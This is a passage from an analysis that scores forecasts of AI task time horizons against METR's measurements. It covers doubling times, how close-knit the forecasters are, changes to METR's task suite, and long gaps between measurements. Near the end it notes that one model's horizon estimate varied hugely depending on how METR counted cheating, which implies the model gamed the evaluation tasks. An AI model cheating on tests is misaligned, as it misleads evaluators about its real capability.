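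The forecasters were predicting results on tasks like METR's, so it would be unfair to grade them this way. But their numbers may have misled anyone who used them to plan for an engineering team.

Some of the gap may arise because the task lengths assume people with different knowledge of the project. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths assume someone who already knows the project, that ratio would turn 2 hours 13 minutes into 11 to 40 hours for an outsider. Greenblatt's 18 hours and Cotra's 24 both fall in that range. The ratio comes from a handful of repair jobs, so it shows only that the two kinds of result can be reconciled.

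The forecasts rank differently again when judged by growth on real work. OpenAI's rates imply a doubling roughly every 150 days at 50% success, though that estimate could be off by a couple of months. Greenblatt's 170 days is close to it, so his forecast may have been too slow for METR's tests but about right for the work he cared about.

### One measure and a small circle of forecasters

These forecasts are much less independent than they look. Kwa and colleagues thank Greenblatt, Cotra and Lifland for feedback on their paper, and Cotra has since joined METR. All of the forecasts were built on METR's chart and were then scored against it, so any flaw in the chart affects both the forecasts and the results.

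Most of the scores also depend on one rounded number, Astra's horizon. If the true horizon were 20 hours, Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time would have been almost exactly right and Cotra's January median would look good.

METR changed its measure while the forecasts were open. When it replaced its first task suite, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, which is more than half a doubling and nearly as large as Cotra's error so far. Cotra also specified software tasks like those METR was using at the time, whereas TH2 includes more open-ended ones.

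Forecasts also can't be checked until METR publishes a measurement, and METR warns that it may measure a model long after its release or not at all. After Mythos Preview in May, METR had no reliable time horizon above 16 hours until late November. The only possible one in between was for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours would have looked too high against the lower figure and far too low against the higher one.
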